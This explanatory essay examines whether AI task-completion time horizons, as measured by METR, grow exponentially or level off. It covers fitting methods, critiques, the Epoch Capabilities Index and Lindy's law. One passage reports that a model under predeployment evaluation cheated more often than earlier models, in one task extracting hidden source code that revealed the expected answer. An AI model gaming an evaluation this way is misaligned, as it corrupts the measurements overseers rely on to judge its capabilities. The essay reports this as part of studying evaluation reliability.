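Suppose AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this task length has been doubling every four months. It might keep doubling, or it might follow a logistic curve that levels off at 40 hours (a working week) or 2,000 hours (a working year).

| Month | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 40 hours | Logistic, ceiling 2,000 hours |
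|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 8 | 4 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| 20 | 32 | 18 | 32 |
| 24 | 64 | 25 | 62 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 39 | 678 |

If a logistic curve starts far below its ceiling K, the gap between the two curves follows a simple rule:

exponential ÷ logistic ≈ 1 + exponential ÷ K

The exponential is therefore twice as high as the S-curve only when the exponential reaches K, the S-curve's ceiling. The S-curve is then at half its ceiling, which is its inflection point. With a ceiling of 40 hours, this happens around month 21.

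Real measurements are about that imprecise. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. A single measurement with that much error can't distinguish the two curves before the inflection point. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, so a series of measurements might reveal a slowdown a little sooner.

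METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing and because, with only the left side of the curve, small changes in the data produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's current set contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A computer can score all of them automatically. METR measures a model's time horizon in three steps:

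1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it has no reliable measurement and uses an expert's figure instead.
2. The AI model attempts each task about six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's results, showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

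Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, and AI models usually finish much faster than people do. A 50% horizon doesn't mean a model solves every task of that length half the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

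The table combines figures from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, with METR's own.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | 1.8–20 hours |
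| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the current task set in January and re-estimated 14 models with it. The time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019, so growth appeared to be speeding up.

The most recent part of that speed-up is uncertain. The horizon grew fourfold in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, doubling every three months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with doubling times from six weeks to eight months, and eight months would be slower than the long-run trend. Lee concludes that the acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

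### Why the newest readings are the weakest

A test can measure a model well only if it includes tasks that are too hard for the model. METR has few very long tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so the data set only a weak upper limit on the model's time horizon. METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The choice of statistical method also matters more as models approach the top of the test. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a calculation mistake in March 2026 lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals five or six weeks of progress, which is small compared with the uncertainty about any single recent model's horizon.

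Cheating is a newer problem. METR's *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depends heavily on how METR treats attempts to cheat.

Critics also object to what the series measures. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a 50% success rate is a low bar. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5, which put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group. METR itself found that models do worse on messier tasks.

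OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents succeeded at tasks from its own research. In October 2026 they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The 50% horizon for this real work was therefore roughly two to four hours, whereas METR had already measured a horizon of at least 16 hours on its own tasks that spring.

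That gap shows that AI is less capable at real work than the benchmark suggests, but not that its progress is slowing. Agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length they could handle at that fairly low success rate had more than doubled in seven months, although staff may also have changed which tasks they delegated. Progress looks slower at 80% success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

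METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the tests useful. AI could therefore keep improving quickly at work that a computer can check while levelling off at other work, and a single curve would not show the difference.

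### Is a four-hour task twice as hard as a two-hour one?

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length.

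They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The reanalysis substantially changes the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly those of the GPT-4 era, and moves some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same success curves. To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted them to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Their estimates scored better than the baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy, although for most individual models the improvement was too small to be statistically clear.

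Growth is still exponential in Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, and they say they don't challenge that finding. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly.

The result does affect how to interpret a future bend. If AI ability rises steadily, the time horizon will rise quickly across task lengths that are about equally hard, and slowly where difficulty increases steeply with length. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than those METR used, which took up to 30 hours, should follow the earlier pattern of difficulty. An apparent plateau at 100 hours might therefore be due to the tasks, with AI improving as fast as before.

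### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses many models' scores on many benchmarks, rather than human task times, to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. This lets Epoch AI compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The index covers more kinds of work than METR's tasks do, but a point on its scale has no everyday meaning.

Steady progress appears as a straight line on this scale. Epoch AI puts growth at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI calculates 16.4 points a year since August 2025 using its own version of the index, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Neither figure suggests a slowdown. Marcus notes that Mythos, which looked dramatic on METR's chart, is not far above the ECI trend.

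Anthropic's own version of the index may be bending upward. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and none to faster growth in training compute.

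A lasting acceleration is difficult to distinguish from a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a one-off step at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. The forum user dprkay redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump combined with a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier slope, also fits well.

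METR cautions that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

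### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

The most detailed statistical case for a bend is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania. It fits a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. On this curve, growth was fastest at the inflection point, 6 June 2025, and slowed after that.

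They also offered an explanation. In their second model, a system's time horizon is the product of two abilities:

horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

The base term covers what a model learns from ordinary training, and the reasoning term applies only to models trained to work through problems step by step. Each follows its own S-curve. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026.

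On this account, reasoning took over just as base ability levelled off, which kept the overall curve looking exponential. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves can grow this way until the last one passes its inflection point. Kurzweil similarly described overlapping S-curves, but he expected new technologies to keep arriving. Ge and colleagues reply that there is no guarantee of another advance as large as reasoning.

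They compared five curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and METR's values. They don't state the unit, but only minutes make sense for horizons of this size. The last column gives the square root of the mean squared error, which shows the size of a typical error.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
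| Base × reasoning, both S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible curves | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible. They write that their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. The title of their later conference paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is much bolder, although the paper's abstract repeats the disclaimer.

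### Does the fit support a bend?

The table of errors is weak evidence for an S-curve. It uses squared errors in minutes, which give the newest models nearly all the weight. A 20% error is 0.8 minutes for GPT-4, whose horizon is 4 minutes, but 27 minutes for GPT-5, whose horizon is 137 minutes. After squaring, the GPT-5 error counts almost 1,200 times as much. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which treats equal percentage errors equally. Ge and colleagues scored that exponential on squared error in minutes, which METR had not tried to minimize, but they had chosen their own single S-curve to minimize it.

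The bottom row of the table shows how much the fitting method matters. The combined exponential model includes METR's simple exponential as a limiting case, in which reasoning adds almost nothing, so it could have matched METR's error of 340. Its error is more than eight times as large. Ge and colleagues fitted the combined models to success and failure on individual tasks, so the errors in the table partly reflect that choice rather than the shape of the curve.

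They also measured every error on the data they had used to fit the curves, and their combined models have more adjustable numbers than METR's. Both features tend to make a curve look better than it would on new data. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the comparison unfair. With only 15 AI models, they had too little data to hold some back for a test.

New models have since provided that test. METR measured 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The fitted curve's inflection point, in June, falls between those releases. Its ceiling is twice the value at that point, so it must be between three and four hours.

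METR had already published a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the date on the preprint, though its error range included the ceiling. Eleven days after that date, METR added Opus 4.6, whose estimate is now about 12 hours. Mythos followed in May at 16 hours or more, which is at least four times the ceiling.

The newer task set gives somewhat higher estimates, about 3 hours for GPT-5 instead of 2 hours 17 minutes. Raising the S-curve's ceiling in proportion puts it at four to five hours, which is close to the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 but still far below Mythos. The single S-curve therefore almost certainly bent too early.

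The model that combines base and reasoning ability is harder to reject. Its projections stay close to METR's old exponential until about July 2026. Starting from GPT-5 and doubling every seven months, that exponential reaches a time horizon of roughly six hours in June 2026. If reasoning ability was then halfway to its limit and base ability was close to its limit, the total could at most about double, to roughly 12 hours. Mythos is above that too, although its measured time horizon is in the range METR considers unreliable.

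Other evidence suggests that base ability may not have levelled off. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take people about three minutes, and this horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Base ability has therefore grown over the long run, though more slowly than METR's horizons. An average over seven years could still hide a recent slowdown.

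People who extrapolated the exponential were wrong too, but they underestimated progress, when most critics had expected them to overestimate it. On 14 January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed about 15 hours. The long-run trend alone implied less than 20 hours. Only five weeks later, Opus 4.6's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative.

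### Lindy's law

In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, used the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted as his leading example of people declaring an S-curve too early. He agrees that every exponential eventually levels off, but argues that anyone who says AI will level off before some particular point should explain why. They could model the inputs, such as data centres and better algorithms. If they consider AI too mysterious to model, he thinks they should use Lindy's law, which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far.

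The rule follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend has lasted t years and will last T in total, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within s more years if T is less than t + s, which means that t/T is greater than t/(t + s). The chance of that is

1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

Alexander starts the trend in 2019, so t is 7. The chance that it ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or about 22%. The median remaining time is seven years. He calls this the average, but the mean under this formula is infinite, because a few trends would last extremely long.

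His start date is a choice, as he admits, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Trend and start date | Years so far | Chance of ending within 2 years | Within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar, 1910 | 116 | 2% | 3% |
| Training compute, 2010 | 16 | 11% | 20% |
| Language models since GPT-1, 2017 by Alexander's dating | 9 | 18% | 31% |
| The "scaling era", 2019 | 7 | 22% | 36% |
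| The boom in AI chip spending, 2023 | 3 | 40% | 57% |
| Reasoning models, late 2024 | 1.7 | 54% | 70% |

Alexander's own wording might favour dating the trend's start later. He applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, and METR's doubling time shortened around 2024. If that was a real change, the trend had lasted about two years when he wrote, and the chance of another change within the next two years would be 50%. That change could be a further acceleration, so the rule doesn't give the chance of a slowdown.

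The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People started writing about AI's growth curve because AI had become impressive, and exponential growth is most impressive near its end. If people always observed a trend in its second half, the chance of it ending within two years would double to 44%.

The rule also assumes that nobody knows anything about the inputs, and for AI that is false. If the trend has to end within nine years, because spending would otherwise outgrow the world economy, the chance that it ends within two is

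(2/9) ÷ (9/16) ≈ 40%

Todd expected growth to slow by 2032. With six years as the limit, the chance is 48%.

However, companies have already committed much of next year's spending on chips and data centres. If that guaranteed one more year of growth, the 40% would fall back to 22%. All these limits apply to growth in spending, and AI's abilities could keep improving after that growth ends if automated research made up the difference.
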